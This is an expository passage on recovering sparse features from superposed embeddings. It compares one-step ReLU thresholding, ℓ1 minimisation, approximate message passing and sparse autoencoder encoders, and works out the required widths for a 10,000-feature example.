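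Once the variance of the interference is at its minimum, training can reduce the loss further only by changing the shape of the interference distribution. Guo and colleagues reconstructed the interference by drawing overlaps at random from the trained matrix, multiplying each by a random feature value and adding them up. The result was close to Gaussian at small widths but skewed at larger ones, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian of the same variance. This skew lowers the loss because only positive interference passes through the ReLU on an inactive feature. It depends mainly on $m/n$ and vanishes as that ratio approaches zero.

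At a width of 307, these changes leave little room to move the ℓ1 boundary. If 50 features are active with values between 0 and 2, reaching the Welch bound reduces the standard deviation of the interference from 0.466 to 0.459 for unit vectors. Making the vectors sum to zero fixes one direction in the 9,693-dimensional null space, which should shift the boundary by about one dimension at most. The skew is harder to assess because none of the theorems covers its effect on non-negative ℓ1 recovery, but that effect should be slight when $m/n$ is only 0.03. The nearly Gaussian interference at small widths also suggests that the overlaps are well spread out, unlike those of opposed pairs or the cyclic arrangement.

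The boundary for trained directions should therefore stay close to 307, well within the band of a few tens of dimensions over which the success rate changes. This is an estimate from the geometry, and running an ℓ1 decoder on a trained equal-norm embedding would test it directly. The estimate is less well supported as $m/n$ grows, because the Welch bound then falls well below the random value and the skew becomes pronounced. In the ordinary model, the estimate would also have to account for any features with zero vectors.

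Learning the directions also makes only a modest difference to the toy model's own loss. Guo and colleagues found that when the directions are frozen and training sets only two parameters, the loss follows the same trend with width as in the fully trained model, with a similar bend.

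## A single threshold step on a fixed set of feature vectors

ℓ1 minimisation copes with overlapping feature vectors because it accepts only candidates that reproduce $h$ exactly. The toy model's one-step readout, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, makes no such comparison, so whatever the other active features add to a dot product stays in the output. For a fixed $W$ with random directions, this removes the boundary for exact recovery altogether. A boundary for support recovery remains, at a much larger width than 307.

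### Interference on one readout

Before the bias, the readout for feature $i$ is

$$w_i^\top W x = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is again the overlap between two feature vectors. With unit vectors, the first term is the feature's own value and the sum is the interference. If the vectors point in random directions, an overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, and its mean square is $1/m$. The interference therefore has mean zero, and its variance is

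$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \ne i} x_j^2 \;\approx\; \frac{k}{m} \times (\text{mean squared active value}).$$

When all 50 active features have value 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{50/m}$, which is 0.40 at a width of $m = 307$, 0.14 at 2,500 and 0.07 at 10,000. If the values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, their mean square is 4/3 and the standard deviation is about 15% larger.

The mean interference is zero when averaged over random matrices. For one fixed matrix and non-negative data, each feature has its own small mean interference, because its overlaps with the other features do not quite cancel. At a width of 2,500, this offset is typically about 0.01, and the bias can remove it.

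A sum of 50 small independent terms is close to Gaussian. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that for Gaussian feature vectors, once the length of $h$ is fixed, the readings of the inactive features are independent and exactly Gaussian, and those of the active features have almost the same spread around a common value near 1. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* compares a Gaussian-tail estimate of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 features, with 40,000 trials per setting. The agreement improved as failures became rarer, which is the regime that matters for support recovery.

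Radio engineers call this interference self-noise. *On-Off Random Access Channels* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2009) studies many transmitters that share one channel. Each sends its own codeword or stays silent, and the receiver has to work out which ones are transmitting. A transmitter corresponds to a feature, and its codeword to the feature's vector. Strengthening the signals overcomes outside noise but not self-noise, which grows in proportion to them.

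### Exact values

For an active feature, the one-step readout returns the right value only if

$$(\|w_i\|^2 - 1)\,x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\,x_j + b_i = 0.$$

When active values vary continuously and independently, this equation holds with positive probability only if every coefficient in it is zero. That requires the feature's vector to have length 1, its bias to be zero, and its vector to be orthogonal to that of every other active feature. Random directions practically never satisfy the last condition. With two or more active features, the chance of exact recovery is therefore zero at every width, so there is no boundary between success and failure. This is true even at width 10,000, where $W$ is square and inverting it would give $x$ exactly.

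A carefully arranged $W$ can partly avoid this. With 5,000 opposed pairs in 5,000 dimensions and no bias, the output is exact unless both features in some pair are active, so it is exact for about 88% of inputs. This arrangement needs a width of at least $n/2$, because $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ vectors with no positive overlaps between them.

Reading out with a separate matrix $B$ instead of $W^\top$ does not help much either. The product $B^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, so it cannot be the identity when $m < n$. If its diagonal entries are all 1, the mean square of its off-diagonal entries is at least the Welch bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses a floor of this kind to rule out linear readouts with errors much smaller than $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. It also notes that the floor does not prevent a threshold from identifying active binary features.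 Thresholding requires the total interference to stay below a margin, but the individual errors can be well above zero.

### Small values

Support recovery has a difficulty of its own, which is that a feature with a very small value looks inactive. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, measured this effect for a decoder that picks the $k$ features whose vectors have the largest dot products with $h$, ignoring sign. Without outside noise, it finds the right features with high probability when

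$$m > \frac{8}{R}\,k\ln(n-k), \qquad R = \frac{\text{smallest squared active value}}{\text{mean squared active value}}.$$

For 50 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the smallest is about 0.04 on average, so $R$ is about 0.001 and the formula gives a width of around 3 million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the conclusion for the common example still holds because even at a width of 10,000, random feature directions produce interference with a standard deviation of 0.08, twice the smallest active value.

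With the continuous values that Guo and colleagues used, a one-step readout of random feature vectors therefore has no support-recovery boundary at any width that compresses the data. Whether ℓ1 minimisation succeeds does not depend on the sizes of the values. The one-step readout has a boundary only if the active values are bounded away from zero, so from here on they are all 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their features to 0 and 1 for the same reason.

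### Typical inputs

Readings of inactive features now cluster around 0 and those of active features around 1, all with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. A common bias of $-\theta$ recovers the support if all 9,950 inactive readings are below $\theta$ and all 50 active ones are above it.

The largest of $N$ independent standard Gaussian variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large. That is 4.29 for the inactive features and 2.80 for the active ones. With the threshold at one half, the inactive features are the binding constraint, because there are so many more of them. They require $4.29\sqrt{k/m} < 1/2$, or

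$$m > 8k\ln(n-k) \approx 3{,}700.$$

This is the 2008 condition with $R = 1$. A higher threshold works better because it gives the larger group more room. Placing $\theta$ at about 0.6 balances the two kinds of error, and the requirement becomes $(4.29 + 2.80)\sqrt{k/m} < 1$, or

$$m > 2k\left(\sqrt{\ln(n-k)} + \sqrt{\ln k}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}500.$$

Fletcher and colleagues gave this formula in 2009 as a sufficient condition, with half the constant because their measurements are complex. Li and colleagues prove that it is a true boundary for Gaussian feature vectors in the limit of large $k$ and $n/k$. A suitable bias recovers the support with probability approaching 1 above the boundary, but every common bias fails below it.

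At the size of the common example, neither formula gives the midpoint of the transition. The approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ overestimates the largest of a finite number of Gaussian readings. Using the actual Gaussian tails gives the following widths for inputs with exactly 50 active features.

| Threshold | Width for 50% success | Width from the limiting formula | Success at that width | Width for 99% success |
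|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2,900 | 3,700 | 92% | 4,500 |
| Best for each width | 2,100 | 2,500 | 80% | 3,700 |

Success rises from 50% to 99% over about 1,600 dimensions with either threshold, whereas the ℓ1 transition seems to take only a few tens. The threshold step's transition also sharpens slowly as the problem grows. Li and colleagues calculate the success rate near the boundary for outputs that combine two features. For single features, the same argument about extreme readings gives a transition width proportional to $k$, while the boundary is proportional to $k\ln n$, so the relative width shrinks only as $1/\ln n$.

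At the ℓ1 boundary of 307, a threshold of one half would wrongly mark more than a thousand inactive features as active. How much worse the one-step readout is than ℓ1 minimisation depends on how sparse the data are. When $\ln k$ is negligible compared with $\ln n$, both boundaries are close to $2k\ln n$, so a single threshold step with the best bias is as good as ℓ1 to first order. When $\ln k$ and $\ln n$ are nearly equal, the one-step readout needs about $8k\ln k$ dimensions and ℓ1 needs far fewer. The common example is between these cases, with $\ln k$ at 42% of $\ln n$, and the limiting formula gives about eight times the ℓ1 boundary.

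Part of this gap comes from the standard of success and part from the decoder. Fletcher and colleagues compare their 2008 decoder with the lasso, which minimises squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty. To recover the support when noise is very weak, the lasso needs about $2k\ln(n-k) + k + 1$ dimensions, or 970 here. Simple correlation needs nearly four times as many when the active values are equal, and the ratio grows when some of them are small.

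Unlike ℓ1 minimisation, the one-step readout uses the overlaps directly, so reducing the overlaps moves its boundary. A tight frame of unit vectors multiplies the variance of the interference by $(n-m)/(n-1)$. If the interference stays close to Gaussian, this lowers one limiting width from 3,700 to about 2,700 and the other from 2,500 to about 2,000.

### Guarantees for typical inputs

The Gaussian estimates describe random matrices. For a fixed matrix, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee in terms of quantities that one can compute from $W$. Each feature is active independently with probability $p$ and has value 1. They choose the bias

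$$b_i = -\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2 - p\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}.$$

The first part puts the threshold halfway between the readings for an inactive and an active feature, and the second subtracts the mean interference. If the vectors have unit length and sum to zero, every feature has the same bias, $-\tfrac12 + p$, which is −0.495 in the common example.

With this bias, the input to the ReLU is

$$\|w_i\|^2\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}(x_j - p).$$

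The output is positive for exactly the active features as long as the sum is smaller in size than $\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2$ for every $i$. Each term in the sum has mean zero and is no larger than the largest overlap, $\mu$. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, limits the probability that the sum is too large for one feature. Adding this probability over all $n$ features (a union bound) limits the chance of any error. For a tight frame of unit vectors, the result is that the support is correct with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ when the expected number of active features satisfies

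$$k \le m\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

So if the largest overlap is small compared with $1/\ln n$, a width of $m$ can handle $k$ up to order $m/\ln n$.

The constants are less useful than the scaling. For a failure probability of 1%, the first term alone requires a width of about 5,800. At that width, the largest overlap among 10,000 random directions would be about 0.07, which makes the bracket negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these directions. If all the overlaps were as small as the Welch bound permits, the required width would be about 6,700. Both figures are larger than the 4,500 that the Gaussian tails give for the same success rate with random vectors, because Bernstein's inequality also covers less well-behaved interference.

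The same theorem also limits the error in the values. If the output is doubled to make up for the bias, every value is within $\delta$ of the truth with high probability when $1/(8\ln(2n/\varepsilon))$ in the theorem is replaced by $\delta^2/(8\ln(2n/\varepsilon))$ and $\mu/6$ by $\delta\mu/6$. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 10 therefore multiplies the main part of the required width by 100, and no finite number of random directions brings the error to zero.

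*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* reaches the same scaling by fixing the active set and then drawing the feature vectors at random. In the absence of outside noise, every linear reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

The active values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as they do not depend on $W$. For values of 1 and an allowed error of one half, the bound is $8k\ln(2n/\delta)$. With $\delta$ at 1%, this is again 5,800, without a term for the largest overlap.

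### A guarantee for every input

A network might instead need the right support on every input with at most $k$ active features. The test that Ivanitskiy and colleagues give for this comes from looking at the two worst cases for each feature. When feature $i$ is inactive, its largest possible reading is the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps, $P_k(i)$. When it is active, the most that the other $k-1$ active features can take away from its reading is the total size of its $k-1$ most negative overlaps, $N_{k-1}(i)$. A bias that separates the two cases exists exactly when

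$$P_k(i) + N_{k-1}(i) < \|w_i\|^2.$$

If this condition holds for every feature, the one-step readout finds the right support on every allowed input, and if it fails for any feature, no choice of bias works. Checking the condition only requires sorting each feature's overlaps, whereas the corresponding property for ℓ1 minimisation is hard to verify for a given matrix.

For a Gaussian matrix, the largest permissible $k$ is provably of order $\sqrt{m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 90%, it lies roughly between $\tfrac14\sqrt{m/\ln(40n^2)}$ and $\tfrac32\sqrt{5m}$. In the common example, the upper bound rules out $k = 50$ only below a width of about 220, and the lower bound guarantees it only from a width of nearly 900,000, which leaves a wide range undecided.

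Among 9,999 Gaussian overlaps with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, the 50 largest add up to about $145/\sqrt{m}$ and the 49 most negative to about $-142/\sqrt{m}$. Their combined magnitude is below 1, as the criterion requires, only when $m$ exceeds 82,000, over eight times the number of features. At a width of 10,000, a Gaussian matrix would meet the criterion with at most about a dozen active features.

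An equiangular tight frame does much better because it has no unusually large overlaps. All its overlaps are $\mu$ or $-\mu$, so the criterion becomes $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ if some feature has enough overlaps of each sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this is always the case when $n > m+1$, which gives an exact limit:

$$k_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac12 \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{m(n-1)}{n-m}} \right\rceil \right\rfloor.$$

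The inner brackets round up and the outer ones round down. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 4{,}950$, the square root is exactly 99, so the limit is 49 active features. The formula would allow 50 at any larger width, but equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of $m$ and $n$. The next one with 10,000 real vectors has a width of 5,050 and overlaps of ±1/101. It can be built from a symmetric Hadamard matrix. With this frame, a one-step readout recovers the support of every input with up to 50 active features. ℓ1 minimisation has a strong threshold of about 870 for non-negative values and also recovers the values.

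### Nearly the square of $k$

Better feature vectors or a separate readout matrix might seem able to avoid the square-root limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that in general they cannot. They let the embedding $W$ and the readout matrix $B$ be any two $m \times n$ matrices and require every coordinate of $B^\top W x$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, for every $x$ with at most $k$ non-zero values between −1 and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2\ln n$ is enough, and the width must be at least of order

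$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

The upper bound uses random vectors with $B = W$. If no overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can add at most $\varepsilon$ to any reading. The largest overlap between random directions is of order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon/k$ requires a width of order $k^2(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$.

Proving the lower bound requires finding one readout that many features disturb in the same direction. The diagonal entries of $M = B^\top W$ must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $m$. A theorem by Noga Alon gives a minimum rank for any matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every group of about $n/(4k)$ features. If $m$ is too small, each group must contain two features whose interference exceeds $\varepsilon/k$.

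The proof then uses a graph in which each feature is a point and a line joins every such pair. Every group of $n/(4k)$ points has a line between at least two of its points, so Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives a minimum number of lines. This minimum is large enough that at least one readout must receive a contribution larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value from each of $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together produces an error greater than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the requirement.

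Adding a bias and an activation function makes little difference to this argument. Suppose that features are 0 or 1 and that an output must be positive exactly when its feature is active. If the activation function is increasing, the linear reading must be higher on every input where the feature is active than on every input where it is not, so a threshold on the linear reading would work as well. After rescaling so that a feature contributes 1 to its own reading, this threshold must be below 1, and $k$ other features that each contribute more than $1/k$ raise an inactive feature's reading above it. The bound of order $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$ therefore also applies to $\mathrm{ReLU}(B^\top h + b)$, including the toy model's own readout.

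The lower bound does not give a number for the common example because its constant is unspecified. The version with a permitted error also requires $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/n}$, which for $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon < 1$ means more than 625,000 features. Garg and colleagues state the binary version for $k < \sqrt{n}$, which the common example satisfies. But their proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of $n/(4k+1)$ features with entries below $1/k$, and that step also appears to need $n$ of order $4k^3$. They focus mainly on much sparser inputs, with $k$ of order $\ln n$.

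### How both scalings can hold

A width of order $k\ln n$ is enough for typical inputs, but a guarantee for every input needs a width of nearly $k^2$, because the overlaps can add up differently. With random directions, each reading receives $k$ contributions of size about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the active set is chosen independently of the feature vectors, these contributions have mixed signs and add up to about $\sqrt{k/m}$, so keeping the sum below a fixed margin takes a width proportional to $k$. The factor $\ln n$ is needed because all $n$ readings must be right at once.

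An adversary who knows $W$ can choose active features whose overlaps with one vector all have the same sign. These overlaps then sum to at least order $k/\sqrt{m}$, which stays below the margin only if $m$ grows as $k^2$. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for a network that computes whether both features in a pair are active. The network needs a width of order $k\ln n$ for random active sets and $k^2\ln n$ for adversarial ones when $\ln k$ is small compared with $\ln n$.

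In the common example, the interference at a width of 4,500 has a standard deviation of 0.11, and a threshold of one half succeeds on 99% of inputs. But for a typical feature, the worst set of 50 active features produces a total interference of 2.2, more than four times the threshold. A 1% failure rate means that about $10^{133}$ of the $10^{135}$ possible active sets fail.

The bound $8k\ln(2n/\delta)$ holds for a fixed active set. To cover every active set with a union bound, the failure probability for each must be $10^{135}$ times smaller, which adds about 311 to the logarithm and raises the required width from 5,800 to about 130,000. In general, the union bound adds the logarithm of the number of active sets, which is roughly $k\ln(n/k)$. Multiplying this by the factor of $k$ in the bound gives a width that scales as $k^2\ln(n/k)$ instead of $k\ln n$. The lower bound by Garg and colleagues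 shows that almost all of this increase is unavoidable for a linear readout, even though union bounds can be wasteful.

ℓ1 minimisation also has separate thresholds for typical inputs (weak) and all inputs (strong), but both are of order $k\ln(n/k)$. Requiring success on every input multiplies the width ℓ1 needs by a constant (a little under three in the common example), but multiplies the width a one-step readout needs by a factor that grows almost in proportion to $k$. This illustrates the general point by Shi and colleagues that a claim about recovery must specify both a model of the inputs and a readout procedure. The toy model's loss averages over random inputs that do not depend on $W$, so the figures for typical inputs are the relevant ones.

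## Decoders that repeat the threshold step

A one-step readout leaves interference in its output, most of which could be removed using information already available. A decoder with a rough estimate of which features are active can calculate how much they disturb the other readings and subtract that amount. Repeating the threshold step with this correction restores the ℓ1 boundary at a width of 307. The one-step readout lacks this boundary because it stops after one step, not because it uses dot products, a bias and a ReLU.

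In the pentagon, the one-step readout returned 0.85 and 0.5 for neighbouring features 1 and 2 at values 1 and 0.5. Subtracting $0.85\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$ from $h$ leaves a residual of $0.15\,w_1$. The decoder can take the dot products of this residual with all five feature vectors, add them to the old estimate and apply a threshold that has shrunk in proportion to the residual. This gives 0.95 and 0.5. Each further pass reduces the error to about a third of its previous size, so the estimate approaches the exact values, which ℓ1 minimisation also returns. When features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, the same procedure approaches ℓ1 minimisation's wrong answer, feature 2 alone.

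### Approximate message passing

With thousands of features, simple repetition works less well, and the decoder needs a correction. The algorithm that Donoho and colleagues introduced in 2009, approximate message passing, starts from the estimate $x^0 = 0$ and the residual $z^0 = h$. For non-negative values it then repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x^t + W^\top z^t - \theta_t\big), \qquad z^{t} = h - Wx^{t} + \frac{a_t}{m}\,z^{t-1},$$

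where $\theta_t$ is a threshold and $a_t$ is the number of positive coordinates in $x^t$. Each pass correlates the residual with every feature vector, adds the old estimate and applies the threshold. It then subtracts from $h$ what the new estimate explains, and adds back a fraction of the previous residual.

On the first pass, the old estimate is zero and the residual is $h$ itself, so

$$x^1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h - \theta_0).$$

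This is the one-step readout with a common bias of $-\theta_0$.

The last term in the formula for $z^t$ is the correction. The first estimate depends on $W$, so its errors are not independent of the overlaps that the second pass uses. Without the correction, these dependencies build up. Donoho and colleagues report that ordinary iterative thresholding, even with the best settings, fails at a noticeably smaller $k/m$ than ℓ1 minimisation. The correction comes from belief propagation, a method in which every measurement sends every feature a separate message that leaves out that feature's own contribution. Belief propagation would update $mn$ messages on each pass. The correction has nearly the same effect but requires updating only $n$ estimates and a residual.

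### How the interference shrinks

The first pass has the same interference as the one-step readout. On later passes only the errors in the current estimate cause interference, so its variance is the squared error divided by $m$. If the interference is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau_t$ and the threshold is $\alpha\tau_t$, then

$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + \tau_t Z - \alpha\tau_t) - x_i\big)^2\Big], \qquad \tau_0^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i^2,$$

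where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This recursion is called state evolution, and it reduces the behaviour of the whole algorithm to a single number per pass.

The boundary comes from what happens when $\tau_t$ is small. Every active value is then large compared with the interference, so an active feature has an expected squared error of $(1+\alpha^2)\tau_t^2$. The threshold lowers its value by $\alpha\tau_t$, and the interference adds a variance of $\tau_t^2$. An inactive feature has an error only when its interference exceeds the threshold. Added over all features, these errors come to $\tau_t^2$ times the expression that the formula for the ℓ1 boundary $m^*$ minimises, with $\alpha$ as the threshold. With the best $\alpha$, therefore,

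$$\tau_{t+1}^2 \approx \frac{m^*}{m}\,\tau_t^2.$$ If $m$ is larger than $m^*$, the best $\alpha$ makes the interference shrink on every pass. It also shrinks when $\tau_t$ is large, because an active value comparable to the interference then adds less than $(1+\alpha^2)\tau_t^2$. If $m$ is smaller than $m^*$, small interference grows whatever the value of $\alpha$, so it can never reach zero. The sizes of the active values do not appear in the condition, which explains why they do not affect this boundary either.

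Donoho and colleagues tested the prediction on problems with 1,000 features, running 1,000 passes on each of 50 random problems per setting. The points where the success rate was 50% followed the ℓ1 curves. Bayati and Montanari then proved in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) that state evolution is correct for Gaussian matrices in the limit of large $n$ and $m$. Success means slightly less here than it does for ℓ1 minimisation. Donoho and colleagues (2013) define it as reaching any chosen error per coordinate, however small, in a number of passes that does not grow with $n$.

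### Two widths for the common example

Iterating the recursion for 50 active features with value 1, and $\alpha = 1.95$, gives the following standard deviations for the interference.

| Pass | Width 400 | Width 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.419 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| 9 | 0.112 | 0.404 |
| 21 | 0.023 | 0.403 |

At a width of 400, the first pass uses a threshold of 0.69, misses about 10 of the 50 active features and wrongly marks about 255 inactive ones. But it still reduces the total squared error from 50 to 34, which is enough to make the second pass less noisy than the first. After a few passes, the variance falls towards zero by 23% per pass.

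At a width of 250, the first few passes also reduce the squared error, but it soon settles at about 41, down from the original 50. Other values of $\alpha$ would change this level but could not bring it to zero.

Just above the boundary, the interference still vanishes, but slowly. Reducing its variance tenfold takes about nine passes at a width of 400 and more than 50 at a width of 320.

### Below the ℓ1 boundary

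Approximate message passing with a ReLU has the same boundary as ℓ1 minimisation, but other decoders can succeed at smaller widths. If the active values vary continuously, 51 dimensions are enough to recover almost every vector with 50 active features. The 50 active vectors span a 50-dimensional subspace that contains $h$, and in 51 dimensions the span of any other 50 random vectors almost never contains it. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) describes a decoder that tries every possible set of 50 vectors until it finds one whose span contains $h$, though this search is impractical.

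A faster way to use fewer dimensions is to give the decoder more information about the data. ℓ1 minimisation uses only the fact that most values are zero, and perhaps that none are negative. Message passing can also use the distribution of the active values. Each pass gives a noisy estimate of every feature, and the decoder can replace the ReLU with the feature's average value given that estimate. Krzakala and colleagues did this with a model in which each value is either zero or Gaussian, and their algorithm learned the fraction of active features and the Gaussian's mean and variance as it ran.

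The gain depends on the data. With 40% of the features active and Gaussian values, ℓ1 minimisation needs a width of about $0.75n$ by the formula for $m^*$, message passing with the right model needs about $0.59n$, and exhaustive search needs just over $0.40n$. When the active values were 1 or −1 but message passing still used a Gaussian model, it barely improved on ℓ1.

In the common example, the gain from knowing the distribution is small. If the decoder knows that every active value is exactly 1, state evolution with the best possible estimate in place of the ReLU puts the boundary at a width of about 270, compared with 307 for the ReLU. This fits the finding in the 2009 paper by Donoho and colleagues that, when $m$ is a very small fraction of $n$, no other function does appreciably better than the threshold if it has to work for every distribution of active values.

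Message passing fails at these widths because it starts far from the true vector, which is the most probable solution, and gets stuck at a worse one on the way. Krzakala and colleagues compare this to a liquid that cools below its freezing point without crystallising. Such a liquid needs a seed crystal, and they designed the matrix to provide the equivalent. They divide the features and the measurements into groups, and each group of measurements involves only nearby groups of features. The first group of features gets extra measurements, so the decoder recovers it easily. Subtracting the recovered features from $h$ leaves less interference for the next group, which the decoder can then recover with fewer measurements. Recovery spreads through the groups in this way. Only the first group needs the extra measurements, so they add little to the total when there are many groups. In simulations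 with 20 groups, the required width came close to the number of active features, and closer as $n$ grew.

This design is called spatial coupling. In *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing*, Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari (2011) proved that with such matrices and a known distribution of continuous values, message passing needs only $k + o(n)$ dimensions, where $o(n)$ becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows. This width is the information limit, the minimum for finding $k$ unknown values. If the values come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, $o(n)$ dimensions are enough. In principle a single real number can store the whole vector, but only with unlimited precision.

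The theorem doesn't give a specific width for the common example, because with $k$ at only 0.5% of $n$, the $o(n)$ term could easily be larger than $k$. The decoder also needs at least a good approximation to the distribution of values. Unlike the ℓ1 guarantee, the theorem's guarantee does not hold uniformly over all sparse vectors.

Spatial coupling does not improve ℓ1 minimisation. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012) explain in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* that ℓ1 minimisation always finds the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values, so it does not get stuck. Below the boundary, that vector is the wrong one. The Donoho–Tanner boundary therefore limits what minimising this sum can recover from a random matrix, but $h$ contains enough information for recovery at a much smaller width.

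A trained network is unlikely to benefit from spatial coupling by accident. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a review, notes that the method applies to compressed sensing because the designer can choose the measurement matrix freely. In the toy model, gradient descent determines the matrix. Guo and colleagues found nearly Gaussian interference at small widths, which does not suggest a favoured group from which recovery could spread.

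### Decoders that learn their steps

A network can also learn to imitate an iterative algorithm. In an unrolled network, each layer carries out one pass of the algorithm, and training sets the matrices and thresholds. The best-known example, LISTA (Gregor and LeCun, 2010), produces its answer after a fixed number of layers instead of running until the estimate stops changing.

Most recent evidence on learned decoders comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another network's activations into sparse features. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a one-step readout with its own matrix in place of $W^\top$. The autoencoder's decoder half then rebuilds the activations by multiplying these features by a learned dictionary, which corresponds to $W$. Sparse coding uses the same kind of dictionary but finds the features for each input by solving an optimisation problem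 with an ℓ1 penalty.

The difference in quality between the encoder's output and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap, because the work of solving many such problems is spread over the encoder's training. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-step encoder has a non-zero gap when $m < n$ and at least two features can be active at once. If the encoder is exact when features 1 and 2 are active separately and together, neither feature can affect the encoder's output for the other. If this held for every pair, the product of the encoder's matrix and $W$ would be the identity, which is impossible because the product has rank at most $m$. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse vector, so it does not establish how large the gap is on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues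 point out that the argument does not apply to unrolled networks such as LISTA, because they refine their estimate repeatedly.

The experiment measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features with Gaussian values. The score was the average correlation between true and recovered values, after matching each recovered feature to a true one. The experiment compared the standard encoder with three alternatives: an encoder with hidden layers, full sparse coding, and a sparse autoencoder followed by an optimiser that improves its output for each input.

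- **True values available for training.** An encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder.
- **True dictionary given.** Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder, and optimising each input separately gave the highest score.
- **Neither given.** Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods, which were close to one another.

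A good decoder can gain little advantage in these settings. The formula for $m^*$, which is only a rough guide at this size, gives a width of 7.9, so at 8 dimensions even ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary would often fail. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of features and dimensions, sparse coding had a larger advantage over the one-step encoder where compressed sensing predicts recovery. They also repeated the first comparison with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, where the ℓ1 boundary is at about 104 dimensions. The gap between the one-step encoder and those with a hidden layer was slightly larger than in the original run. This is expected in theory, because at 200 dimensions only the decoder's limits prevent exact recovery.

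The results on a real language model are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods, each with 16,896 features, on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small.

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step encoder | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

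The interpretability score measures how accurately one copy of GPT-4o could predict where a feature would be active, using another copy's description of the feature. The encoder with a hidden layer did better than the one-step encoder on all three measures. Iterative sparse coding used far fewer features but had the largest error, which the paper attributes to poor tuning. Nobody knows GPT-2's true features, so none of these figures measures recovery directly.

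*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) relies on compressed sensing for the guarantee that sparse coding can separate superposed features. An earlier preprint by the same group, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), plots published sparse autoencoders for large models against the curve $m = k\log(n/k)$, leaving out constant factors. That curve describes what sparse coding could recover, and a one-step encoder may fail well within that limit. Klindt and colleagues leave open which sparse coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that closing the gap between one-step encoders and sparse coding takes both an encoder that can find the best code and training that leads it to that code.

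### More layers after the bottleneck

Changing the activation function does not substitute for more steps. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) shows that replacing the toy model's ReLU with any other function applied to each reading separately improves the loss by at most a constant factor at high sparsity. Such a function receives only the sum of a feature's value and the interference, so it cannot separate the two. A second layer can partly separate them because it receives the first estimates of all the other features.

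State evolution gives a rough estimate of how much width extra passes could save. With active values of 1, a single threshold step recovers the support of 99% of inputs in the common example at a width of 3,700, where the interference has a standard deviation of 0.116. Repeated passes reach the same level at much smaller widths. The last pass switches to the threshold that best separates active features from inactive ones.

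| Passes | Width for 99% support recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 |
| 2 | about 1,100 |
| 3 | about 700 |
| 5 | about 500 |
| 9 | about 400 |

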